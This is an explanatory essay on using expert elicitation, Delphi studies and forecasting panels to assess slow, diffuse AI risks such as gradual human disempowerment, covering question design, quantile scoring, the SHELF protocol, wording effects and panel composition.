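# Expert elicitation and Delphi studies on slow, diffuse AI risks

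## What is expert elicitation, and why use it for slow AI risks?

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect judgements, usually with stated uncertainty, from people with relevant knowledge. Climate scientists, engineers and public-health researchers use it when a decision is due before the evidence is complete. A Delphi study is a form of expert elicitation that surveys anonymous experts in repeated rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Researchers now use such methods to study artificial intelligence (AI), including possible harms that would develop slowly and spread across a whole society.

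Gradual disempowerment is one such effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In this account, these institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the population educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens. The paper compares the result to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on their citizens. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing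 workers can spend the profits on lobbying.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual disempowerment account and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An expert could therefore reject gradual disempowerment because they doubt either that this progress will continue or that it would have the effects described.

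Gradual disempowerment is a diffuse risk, a possible harm that builds up gradually across society with no single event or date to mark it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It does allow for a final critical event that triggers a catastrophe once society has lost its resilience. Even then, most of the harm would have built up before that event.

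### Why a date is the wrong answer

Suppose two economists agree that labor's share of US income will be 60 percent in 2030 and then fall by one point a year. An interviewer asks each when workers will have lost their economic influence. One answers 2040 because she sets the threshold at 50 percent, and the other answers 2060 because he sets it at 30 percent. Their dates differ by twenty years although they expect the same decline. Two other economists might both answer 2040 while expecting labor's share to follow different paths.

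Past data cannot settle the matter either. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor has received around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, so a forecaster who extrapolates from that record will predict no change. But production depended on human labor throughout that period, and the worry is about what happens if it no longer does. Other statistics could be more misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise during the first stretch of automation and then collapse before automation is complete. Someone tracking wages would see them rise until quite late, and GDP could grow throughout.

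For culture and politics, even deciding what to measure is difficult. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers often lack external reference points for judging how far these systems still serve people. They suggest new indicators (measured quantities that stand for a wider social condition), such as AI's share of GDP or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. New indicators have little history to extrapolate, so any forecast of them has to rest largely on judgement about causes.

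### The origins of Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank with close ties to the Air Force, faced a similar lack of data in the early Cold War. RAND researchers Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panel as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360, which reduced the ratio of highest to lowest from 100 to about 2. This narrowing is evidence of agreement but not of accuracy, because no war ever tested the estimates.

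RAND kept the study secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, then described the procedure as a series of questionnaires with "controlled opinion feedback" in between. The researchers control the feedback by deciding what passes from one expert to another. They might pass on a summary of the group's estimates or a reason that one member gave, but no names, and the experts do not debate face to face. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, explain that this was supposed to prevent the problems of committees, where a good speaker can win with a bad argument, members dislike abandoning a view they have defended in public, and people drift toward the majority.

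Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, set out the defining features, which textbooks usually count as four:

- anonymity, since nobody learns who gave which answer;
- repetition over two or more rounds;
- controlled feedback between the rounds;
- a statistical group answer, typically a median, in place of a negotiated text.

Whether the rounds bring a panel closer to the truth is a separate, long-standing question. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

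### Medians, quartiles and quantiles

Suppose five experts estimate labor's share of US GDP in 2050 and answer 35, 48, 52, 55 and 58 percent. The median is the middle answer, 52. The quartiles cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers. With five answers, a common convention uses the second and fourth, here 48 and 55, so the interquartile range is 7 points wide. If the most pessimistic expert changes 35 to 10, the mean drops from 49.6 to 44.6, but the median and interquartile range don't change. Using them protects the group answer from one wild guess, but also hides a lone dissenter who may be right.

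*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967, Olaf Helmer under his full surname) made the interquartile range part of the procedure. Researchers invite anyone whose answer lies outside that range to defend or reconsider it. In the example, they would invite the experts who answered 35 and 58 to do so.

All of this describes disagreement between experts. To measure how unsure each expert is, researchers use quantile forecasts. A quantile forecast is a value that the expert thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. An expert who gives 40, 52 and 59 as her 10, 50 and 90 percent quantiles sees one chance in ten that labor's share will be below 40, even odds that it will be below 52, and one chance in ten that it will exceed 59. All five experts could give the same median of 52 even if each of them allowed for anything from 30 to 60. The interquartile range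 of their medians would then be zero, and a reader who saw only that figure would greatly overestimate how much the panel knows.

Getting honest quantiles from people takes care. In his 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, M. Granger Morgan describes a colleague estimating how long a drive to the airport could take. The colleague first says 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and he raises his maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best guess last, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. This tendency to keep later estimates close to a number already seen is called anchoring.

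### A first attempt at slow change

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study was an early attempt to use Delphi to forecast the future of society as a whole, up to fifty years ahead. They invited about 150 people to join six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They sent each panel four questionnaires, about two months apart. Eighty-two people answered at least one, and just over half of them were RAND staff or consultants.

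The science panel's four questionnaires illustrate the steps. The first asked members to name inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years, and the researchers condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second, members divided their probability for each item among time intervals, and the researchers used these answers to calculate the year by which each member gave the item a 50% chance of happening. The third reported the consensus where there was one and asked members who disagreed for their reasons. The fourth included the minority's reasons and asked again about the items still in dispute.

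One item concerned the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change personality:

| Estimate | Median year | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| Second | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| Third | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

The median moved by 67 years. However, Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item because they suspected that members were interpreting it differently, so some of the movement probably reflects a clearer question rather than a change of mind. Across the repeated questions on four of the panels, the final interquartile range was typically about five-eighths of the first. This slightly overstates how much the method narrowed disagreement, because the researchers had dropped some of the items that divided the panels most and seemed less important.

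On average, the interquartile range for an event was about as long as the time until its median date, so an event with a median date 36 years ahead had quartiles about 36 years apart. The year by which members felt 90 percent sure an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave it even odds.

Two of the panels dealt with clearly gradual change. Nearly all members of the automation panel considered unemployment a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought that countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. The population panel's question suited gradual change better, because members estimated birth and death rates over time up to 2050 instead of saying when overpopulation would "happen". The researchers then derived a population curve for each member and took the median and quartiles for every year.

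Elsewhere the study ran into the same problem as the two economists. Gordon and Helmer list among their mistakes asking for a specific date for something that was "inherently a matter of gradual development".

### Related methods

Delphi is one of several related methods, and reports on AI often use their names loosely. The methods differ mainly in who answers and what respondents learn before giving their final answers.

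| Method | Who answers | What respondents see | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | A sample from a defined group, such as published AI researchers | Nothing from the others | The spread of opinion at one moment |
| Canvassing | Whichever of many invited experts choose to reply | Nothing from the others | Mostly written answers, with no claim to a representative sample |
| Delphi study | A chosen, anonymous panel | Group answers and reasons, between rounds | A group median and spread, with reasons |
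| Real-time Delphi | A chosen, anonymous panel whose members return at will | The current group results | The same as a Delphi, without fixed rounds |
| Structured quantile elicitation | Usually a small number of specialists | Often only an interviewer's questions; some protocols add the others' estimates | A probability distribution for each quantity |
| Forecasting tournament | Experts, members of the public, or both | Often the crowd's current forecast; scores once outcomes are known | Probabilities with a record of accuracy |

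In practice, the types overlap. A Delphi can ask for quantiles, and a tournament can include rounds of discussion. For diffuse risks, a tournament has the advantage of rewarding accuracy, but organizers can only score questions with a clear outcome, preferably within a few years.

### When elicitation is worth doing

Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, set conditions for using them in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). Morgan argues that elicitation is neither cheap nor easy and should not replace research. It should build on the best research available, and be used only when that research leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision. Eliciting views on gradual disempowerment fits these conditions fairly well, because governments are making decisions about AI now and the data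 that would settle the question may come too late to be of use.

Morgan also insists on numbers rather than words such as "likely". When members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee assigned probabilities to verbal terms, they differed by four orders of magnitude on the lowest probability that "likely" could cover. But people are often overconfident when they give numbers. Across 21 studies with over 10,000 questions in total, he finds that people's stated ranges are persistently too narrow.

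Expert elicitation also requires people with predictive expertise on the topic, and this condition is harder to meet. Morgan warns that extensive knowledge of a subject may give little basis for prediction, and that this doubt grows as the questions move from natural science toward individual and social behavior. Gradual disempowerment depends on the behavior of voters, firms and governments at almost every stage. Gordon and Helmer answered this sort of worry pragmatically, arguing that planners rely on intuitive forecasts anyway and might as well collect them systematically. Their argument is a good reason to record and compare experts' judgements, but it gives no reason to trust them.

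It may help to ask experts for something other than the final number. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a seven-step guide from 2010, recommends elicitation for qualitative questions too, such as where to draw a system's boundaries and how to structure a model of it. For a diffuse risk, these questions come first, since somebody has to decide which indicators represent human influence.

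Energy research offers a more exact precedent. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reviews evidence that experts predict the costs of energy technologies poorly, and that models built on past costs do better. New technologies have no past costs to model, so Sievert and colleagues asked experts only to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customization they need. They then used data on older technologies to turn the ratings into rates of cost decline. For wind, photovoltaic and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Researchers on gradual disempowerment can also ask experts to rate features they can observe, but they can't convert those ratings into rates in the same way, because they have no set of earlier cases in which machines displaced people from most of an economy.

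## How can experts be asked about levels, rates and tipping points?

Suppose a researcher worries that people will come to depend on AI for their work. This worry is too vague for anyone to check a forecast about it later, so the researcher needs a measurable indicator. One candidate is the share of working hours in which people use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of AI experts about this share. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel roughly once a month.

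### From a worry to a question

The indicator came from a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study based on a nationally representative survey of Americans' use of generative AI at work. The researchers can check the forecasts against a later edition of the study. If none appears, they will use a similar survey or, if they find none, the panel's own estimate at the time. The study gives a range, so the question specifies that the midpoint will count.

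Next, the experts need the indicator's history and several target dates. Murphy and colleagues gave experts a recent level and asked for forecasts for the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Three dates let experts who expect the same level in 2030 describe different paths to it, such as a fast start that levels off or a slow start that speeds up.

For each date, the researcher asks for quantiles. Morgan advises starting with the extremes, so the order would be the 10th percentile, the 90th and then the 50th. Murphy and colleagues instead asked for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which leave half of the probability outside the stated range. This is a drawback when the extreme outcomes are the worrying ones. Murphy's team had to estimate the extremes by fitting a curve to each expert's three answers, and they warn that these estimates may be less reliable.

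The panel rewards accurate quantiles with a scoring rule that penalizes errors unevenly. If *x* is the expert's answer for quantile *q* and *y* is the outcome, the penalty is:

- *q* × (*y* − *x*) if the outcome is above the answer;
- (1 − *q*) × (*x* − *y*) if the outcome is below it.

If an expert gives 9 percent as her 25th percentile, her penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1 point when the outcome is 13 percent and 0.75 × 4 = 3 points when it is 5 percent. Overestimates carry three times the penalty of underestimates of the same size, so she minimizes her average penalty by giving a figure that she thinks the outcome is three times as likely to be above as below. This figure is her true 25th percentile.

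Finally, the researcher has to check that the experts understood the question. Software can reject a 25th percentile that is higher than the median, but it can't detect a misreading. Murphy and colleagues vetted their questions extensively but still dropped one about AI tutoring in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

Written reasons can expose such problems. On the work-hours question, one forecaster asked whether a legal brief that used to take five hours and takes 30 minutes with AI should count as half an hour of assisted work or five hours. The same forecaster pointed out that if AI eliminates a job, there may be no hours left to count. The indicator could therefore level off or fall while AI's effect on work keeps growing. Someone studying gradual disempowerment would need a second indicator, such as labor's share of income.

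### The Sheffield procedure

The work-hours question went to hundreds of people through an online form. A researcher can do more with a handful of specialists who meet for a day or two. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) at the University of Sheffield as a package of documents, templates and software for such meetings. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares SHELF with four other protocols for use in healthcare decisions.

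A SHELF session on one quantity runs roughly as follows:

1. The facilitator gives the experts a summary of the evidence, agrees the exact definition with them and lets them practice on an unrelated quantity.
2. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, then a median, and then values that divide the range further.
3. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and shows the group all the curves.
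4. The experts discuss why their curves differ.
5. The group agrees on a new set of judgements, and the facilitator fits a single curve to them.
6. The experts look at what the curve implies, for example at its 10th and 90th percentiles, and correct it if it doesn't match what they meant.

The UK government's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* describes four ways to carry out the second step. In the bisection method, the expert names the value that splits the range into two equally likely parts, then splits each part again the same way, which gives the quartiles. In the tertile method, the expert names two values that split the range into three equally likely parts. In the probability method, the researcher chooses the values, and the expert says how likely the outcome is to fall below each one. In the trial roulette method, the expert spreads chips over a row of bins. With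 20 chips, each chip stands for 5 percent, so putting eight in the "10 to 20 percent of work hours" bin gives that range a 40 percent chance.

The fifth step seems to risk the committee problems that Delphi's inventors wanted to avoid. To limit them, the SHELF facilitator asks what an imaginary person, called the rational impartial observer in the lecture outline from HSTalks, would believe after seeing every expert's curve and hearing the discussion. An expert who still thinks the others are wrong can accept that an outsider would give the others' views some weight. The agreed curve therefore need not match what any member of the group believes.

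SHELF suits a question such as labor's share of income in 2040, where the reasons for disagreement matter as much as the numbers. Using it to cover twenty indicators at three dates each would be slow.

### What the work-hours forecasts imply

The median expert on the panel expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of US work hours at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues compare this with 4.1 percent in November 2024. The share would therefore multiply by 18 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 4.4 in about 6.1 years, and the implied yearly growth rate is

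(18 ÷ 4.1)^(1 ÷ 6.1) − 1 ≈ 0.27, or 27 percent.

This growth couldn't last, because at the same rate AI would be assisting every hour of work by about 2038. The rate also depends on the starting point, and the panel saw a baseline of 2.0 percent for September 2024, which came from an earlier version of the study. Reaching 18 percent from 2.0 requires growth of about 42 percent a year. The question described the 2.0 as the average of a range that it gave as 1.3 to 5.4 percent, but the middle of that range is about 3.4. The other starting point, 4.1 percent, is the middle of a later range, 1.6 to 6.6.

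The panel's median for the end of 2025, its nearest forecast, was 4 percent. This was double the baseline the experts were shown but slightly below the revised figure of 4.1 percent for a year earlier. If they had seen the revised figure, they would probably have given higher answers for 2025, and perhaps for 2030 too.

Asking for levels and calculating the rate is still better than asking for the rate directly, because small differences in a growth rate compound. A level of 4.1 percent that grows by 27 percent a year reaches about 18 percent at the end of 2030, while one that grows by 35 percent a year reaches about 26 percent. An expert who gives only a rate might not notice how much these results differ.

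Quantiles at two dates also imply when the share might cross a threshold, so there is no need to ask experts for the year. The table below uses an arbitrary threshold of 15 percent and an assumed constant growth rate in each row.

| Median expert's answer | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | Reaches 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile | 14% | 28.4% | April 2028 |
| 50th percentile | 8% | 18% | April 2030 |
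| 25th percentile | 5% | 9% | August 2033 |

If the share only ever rises, the chance that it has crossed 15 percent by a given date equals the chance that it is at 15 percent or more on that date. The table therefore implies a one-in-four chance of crossing by April 2028, an even chance by April 2030 and a three-in-four chance by August 2033. The first two dates lie between the target years, and using straight lines instead of growth curves moves them by less than three months. The third lies beyond 2030, and a straight line would move it to 2035. A question about 2035 would have been more useful here than the one about 2025.

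These figures describe a typical expert's uncertainty and leave out disagreement between experts. A quarter of the panel gave a median of 9 percent or less for 2030, and a quarter gave 30 percent or more. When Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' curves, the middle half of the combined curve ran from 7.3 to 34.6 percent. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53 percent of the variance, and disagreement for the rest.

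### Asking about tipping points

Projecting from a growth rate means assuming that future change will resemble present change. But some accounts of gradual disempowerment include a tipping point, a level beyond which a change sustains itself or becomes hard to reverse. Climate scientists faced a similar problem with ice sheets and ocean currents. Between October 2005 and April 2006, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked 52 experts about it for *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009).

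The researchers defined each tipping point by the state in which the system would end up:

- **Atlantic overturning circulation:** sinking of surface water in the Labrador Sea stops permanently, and the flow of deep water over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland falls by at least 80 percent.
- **Greenland ice sheet:** Greenland becomes largely ice-free.
- **West Antarctic ice sheet:** West Antarctica becomes an archipelago.
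- **Amazon rainforest:** at least half of its area turns into savannah, grassland or seasonal forest, on the assumption that people clear no more than 20 percent of the forest.
- **El Niño:** average conditions in the tropical Pacific shift toward those of an El Niño year.

Because an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, the researchers asked for the probability of triggering the change rather than the date the ice would be gone. Triggering meant that the change started or that its later start became inevitable. So that the experts did not have to predict emissions, each answered for three "corridors", or bands of possible temperature paths up to 2200: warming of less than 2°C, 2 to 4°C, and more than 4°C above the level in 2000.

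There was little evidence on these systems, so Kriegler and colleagues let each expert give a lower and an upper probability. The two bounds work like prices for a bet that pays $1 if the change is triggered. An expert with a range of 0.3 to 0.6 would buy the bet for up to 30 cents, sell it for 60 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between. Experts who knew nothing could answer 0 to 1. The experts first said whether triggering was more likely than not, then ruled out verbal labels that contradicted their beliefs, and then gave numbers. The software checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

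Nine of the 52 gave no probabilities at all. Among the other 43, a third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. The lower ends were still informative:

| Warming by 2200 | Answers with a lower probability of zero | Minimum chance of triggering at least one change, experts weighted equally | Same, with the weights that give the lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2°C | 71% | 0.10 | 0 |
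| 2–4°C | 33% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Over 4°C | 10% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper limits were close to 1 in almost every case, so the study provides a useful minimum for the risk but almost no information about the maximum. Readers could easily miss this. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *The odds of tipping* (2009) gives the chance for 2 to 4°C of warming as one in six without mentioning that this is a minimum.

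Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge two possible biases. Scientists who worry about tipping points may have been keener to take part, and naming an event may lead people to give it some probability. Letting experts set their lower probability at zero reduces the second bias, and they often did so.

Much of this design would work for AI. A researcher can describe an end state, such as one in which banks make most lending decisions without staff who can overrule the software, and would need more than five years to rebuild such a staff. Asking about the trigger separately also makes sense, because a society could become locked into a dependence long before the effects are obvious. The climate experts also judged how one tipping point would change the odds of another. Similar questions could test the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that losing economic influence makes political influence harder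 to keep.

The climate definition of a tipping point doesn't carry over to a society's dependence on AI. Armstrong McKay et al. (2022) cite a definition of a climate tipping point as a critical threshold at which a tiny disturbance can qualitatively change a system's state or development. Physicists can look for such a threshold in models and in traces of past climates. Dependence on AI has no agreed model or past cases, and people can change course once they see where things are heading. An expert who gives a 40 percent chance of "irreversible" dependence may mean that reversal would be impossible, very expensive or just unpopular. AI also has no single measured driver, like global temperature, on which all the questions can depend. A researcher would have to describe levels of AI capability or adoption in words, which experts may interpret differently.

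Definitions caused trouble even in climate science. Kriegler and colleagues changed the wording for El Niño late in the study and had to leave out the answers of one expert who had responded only to the original wording.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys authors from leading machine-learning conferences, has tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning them different versions of a question. It asks some in how many years there will be a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance that machines can do a certain thing, and gives others fixed years and asks for the probability. The answers should trace the same probability curve, but researchers given fixed years tend to make later forecasts. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90 percent implies that the thing will happen. By the same logic, the panel's experts might not name April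 2030 if asked directly when AI will assist 15 percent of work hours.

The choice of noun mattered far more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One group forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047. Another group forecast the same for every *occupation*, and the combined forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The occupation group had first considered particular jobs, which may have made them think of obstacles that the word "task" does not bring to mind.

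The survey's results on disempowerment are similarly puzzling. One group of researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause such an outcome. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause that outcome.

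Because respondents were randomly assigned, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain these gaps. So answers to a single wording are weak evidence of what experts believe about a slow change, even with thousands of respondents. Using two wordings takes little extra effort, and the gap between the answers gives a rough idea of how settled the opinions are.

### Questions that a later panel settles

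Some of the most important questions can never be answered by a statistic, so researchers can instead ask experts to predict what a panel will say at a later date. Murphy and colleagues did this with three descriptions of AI in 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best human minds and workers, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, they predicted that 23 percent would choose rapid progress.

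The paper originally reported this as a 23 percent *chance* of rapid progress. A pseudonymous critic, following up another reader's objection, showed why the two differ. Imagine an expert who does believe that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 90 percent of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, she expects 20 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best prediction of the panel's vote is then

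0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 36 percent.

Another expert could rule out rapid progress and still answer 23 percent, because he thinks many of his colleagues will misjudge the situation. Readers who see only the number can't tell his view from that of someone who expects very fast progress and a divided panel.

The research team accepted the point and corrected the paper to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid description. The report is now accurate, but we still can't tell what respondents had in mind. The descriptions ran to several pages, and at least one forecaster admitted having misread the question. If most of the others gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original wording was close to correct.

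The critics also objected to the descriptions offered. Even in the slow-progress description, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option to choose, and the list may have suggested that large advances were certain.

The team asked about votes because votes can be scored by counting how many panelists choose "rapid progress", while a forecast of rapid progress itself can't be graded objectively. They also argued that a stubborn expert's forecast of the group may be more informative than his own opinion. Both arguments have some force, but the team could still ask for the expert's own probability as well, as the critic recommended. The panel already answers some questions that the researchers say they will never score, including one on AI's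 overall effect on society by 2040.

For diffuse risks, a vote by a later panel has a further weakness, because people who have lived with a gradual change for ten years may no longer see it as a loss. The panel of 2035 could report that human influence is intact by a standard that today's experts would reject. The panel's membership can also change. The question in the first survey described the panel as 40 percent computer scientists and 10 percent economists, while a similar question in the second survey gave 30 and 20 percent. Murphy and colleagues plan to reweight the votes or recruit a matching panel if the mix changes significantly. To limit the drift in standards, researchers could write down today what would count as a loss of influence, with examples, and have the later panel judge against that text.

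## Who should be on the panel, and how should their answers be weighted?

Few people know enough about AI, economics and politics to forecast how AI will affect democracy or wages. An AI researcher may have a good idea of which office tasks software will be able to do in 2035, but little idea of how employers will respond. A labor economist may know how employers respond to new software, but not whether anyone will build it. A political scientist may understand how governments treat voters whose work has lost its value, but needs the other two to estimate how much work will lose its value.

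A researcher can mix these specialists on one panel, ask each group only about the part of the question it knows, or add people who are good at forecasting in general. The choice depends partly on how much expertise improves a forecast.

### What expertise buys

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test. For almost twenty years he collected forecasts of political and economic events from experts in politics, academia, business and journalism, and in 2005 he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. The Long Now Foundation (2007) counts 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios counts more than 82,000 predictions. Both figures probably cover the same data, because each question asked for three ratings. Participants rated three possible outcomes by dividing 10 points among them, for example GDP growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, and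 above 3.25 percent (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

Tetlock scored the answers on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. He also scored discrimination, which is high when someone gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who gives every country the average risk of a coup can be well calibrated but has no discrimination.

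In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says his main finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. Experts also struggled to beat people from other fields on questions in their own field, and often failed to beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the conclusion many reviewers drew from Tetlock's book, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

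Most of the original forecasts looked one to five years ahead. Tetlock had also put some longer-range questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score them. They used two "slow-motion variables", which rarely change: whether a country would become a declared nuclear power, and whether its borders would change. Participants gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

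| Topic | Specialists among the forecasters | Cases that changed within 25 years | Specialists' error | Others' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 4 of 13 in 1988, 11 of 34 in 1997 | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 34 in 1997 | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The proliferation specialists did better mainly because they were better at identifying the countries that went nuclear. The border specialists had no advantage, and errors on borders grew 2.5 times faster as the horizon lengthened. The samples are too small to show why, but one plausible reason is that a nuclear program takes years and leaves visible traces, while borders often move after a war or a collapse that few people predict. If so, expertise should help more in forecasting labor's share of income, which has a long statistical record, than in forecasting how a government will respond to its decline.

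Researchers also have to identify whose expertise helps, and reputation is a poor guide. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts ranked one another consistently, but their rankings predicted the actual scores poorly. Burgman and colleagues therefore favor broadly defined expert groups.

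Confidence may be an even worse guide to accuracy than expertise. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts of research findings, such as the effect of a treatment in an experiment. The forecasts covered 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

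### Three ways to cover the gaps

Some evidence supports mixing disciplines on a panel. From May 2020 to April 2021, the Forecasting Collaborative ran two tournaments in which academics forecast social trends, including political polarization and life satisfaction, month by month for a year. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the forecasts were generally not very good, but multidisciplinary teams and people who had published on the topic did better.

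Mixing professions may change a panel's numbers less than one would expect. Murphy and colleagues made pairwise comparisons between groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts on every question where a higher or lower answer implied more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The groups had 68 to 119 members each, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. Similar answers also don't show that each group reached them independently. An economist who forecasts a mathematics benchmark may be repeating what AI researchers say in public.

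Splitting the question makes better use of what each group knows. Suppose AI researchers give a 30 percent chance that software will be able to do most office work unaided by 2035. Economists then give a 40 percent chance that labor's share will fall below 50 percent by 2040 if this happens, and 10 percent if it doesn't. The overall chance of the fall is

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.19.

Political scientists might then give a 30 percent chance that the government will cut school spending sharply if labor's share has fallen that far, and a 10 percent chance if it hasn't. The overall chance of a sharp cut is 0.19 × 0.30 + 0.81 × 0.10, or about 14 percent, and no one on the panel had to forecast the whole chain to produce it.

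This calculation assumes that AI affects school spending only by lowering labor's share. If the same software also lets the government replace officials and soldiers, the political scientists have to give answers for four combinations of software and labor's share instead of two. If politics also affects the economy, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, the researcher would have to repeat the chain for several dates, and there would soon be more questions than panelists would be willing to answer.

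Bright Line Watch, a research group, has surveyed political scientists about US democracy since 2017. For *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), it asked 568 of them about possible attacks on democratic norms and linked two of the questions in a short chain. Respondents first estimated how likely the Justice Department was to announce an investigation or prosecution of a prominent opposition politician in 2027 or 2028. Bright Line Watch then told them to assume that it had, and asked what would follow. On average they gave a 79 percent chance of charges but only a 7 percent chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. After correcting the first answers for past pessimism, Bright Line Watch put the chance of both an announcement and charges at 39 percent, which implies roughly even odds of an announcement. The same people answered both questions, although criminal lawyers might have been better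 placed to answer the second. Bright Line Watch also warns that some respondents may not have accepted the assumption.

The remaining option is to add superforecasters, people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments. Murphy and colleagues recruited 60. They spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69 percent of the forecasts about AI progress. They expected less progress than the experts on 26 percent and more on 4 percent. For example, the median superforecaster thought driverless cars would provide 8 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert said 20 percent.

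But superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median expert gave 62 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress up to 2025. Most of the superforecasters qualified through geopolitical questions with clear outcomes, and they are best suited to the parts of a chain that resemble those questions, such as whether a legislature will pass a given law by 2030.

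### Why AI experts disagree

Many AI researchers have read little about AI's risks, though they are an obvious choice for the panel. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 answers. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety.

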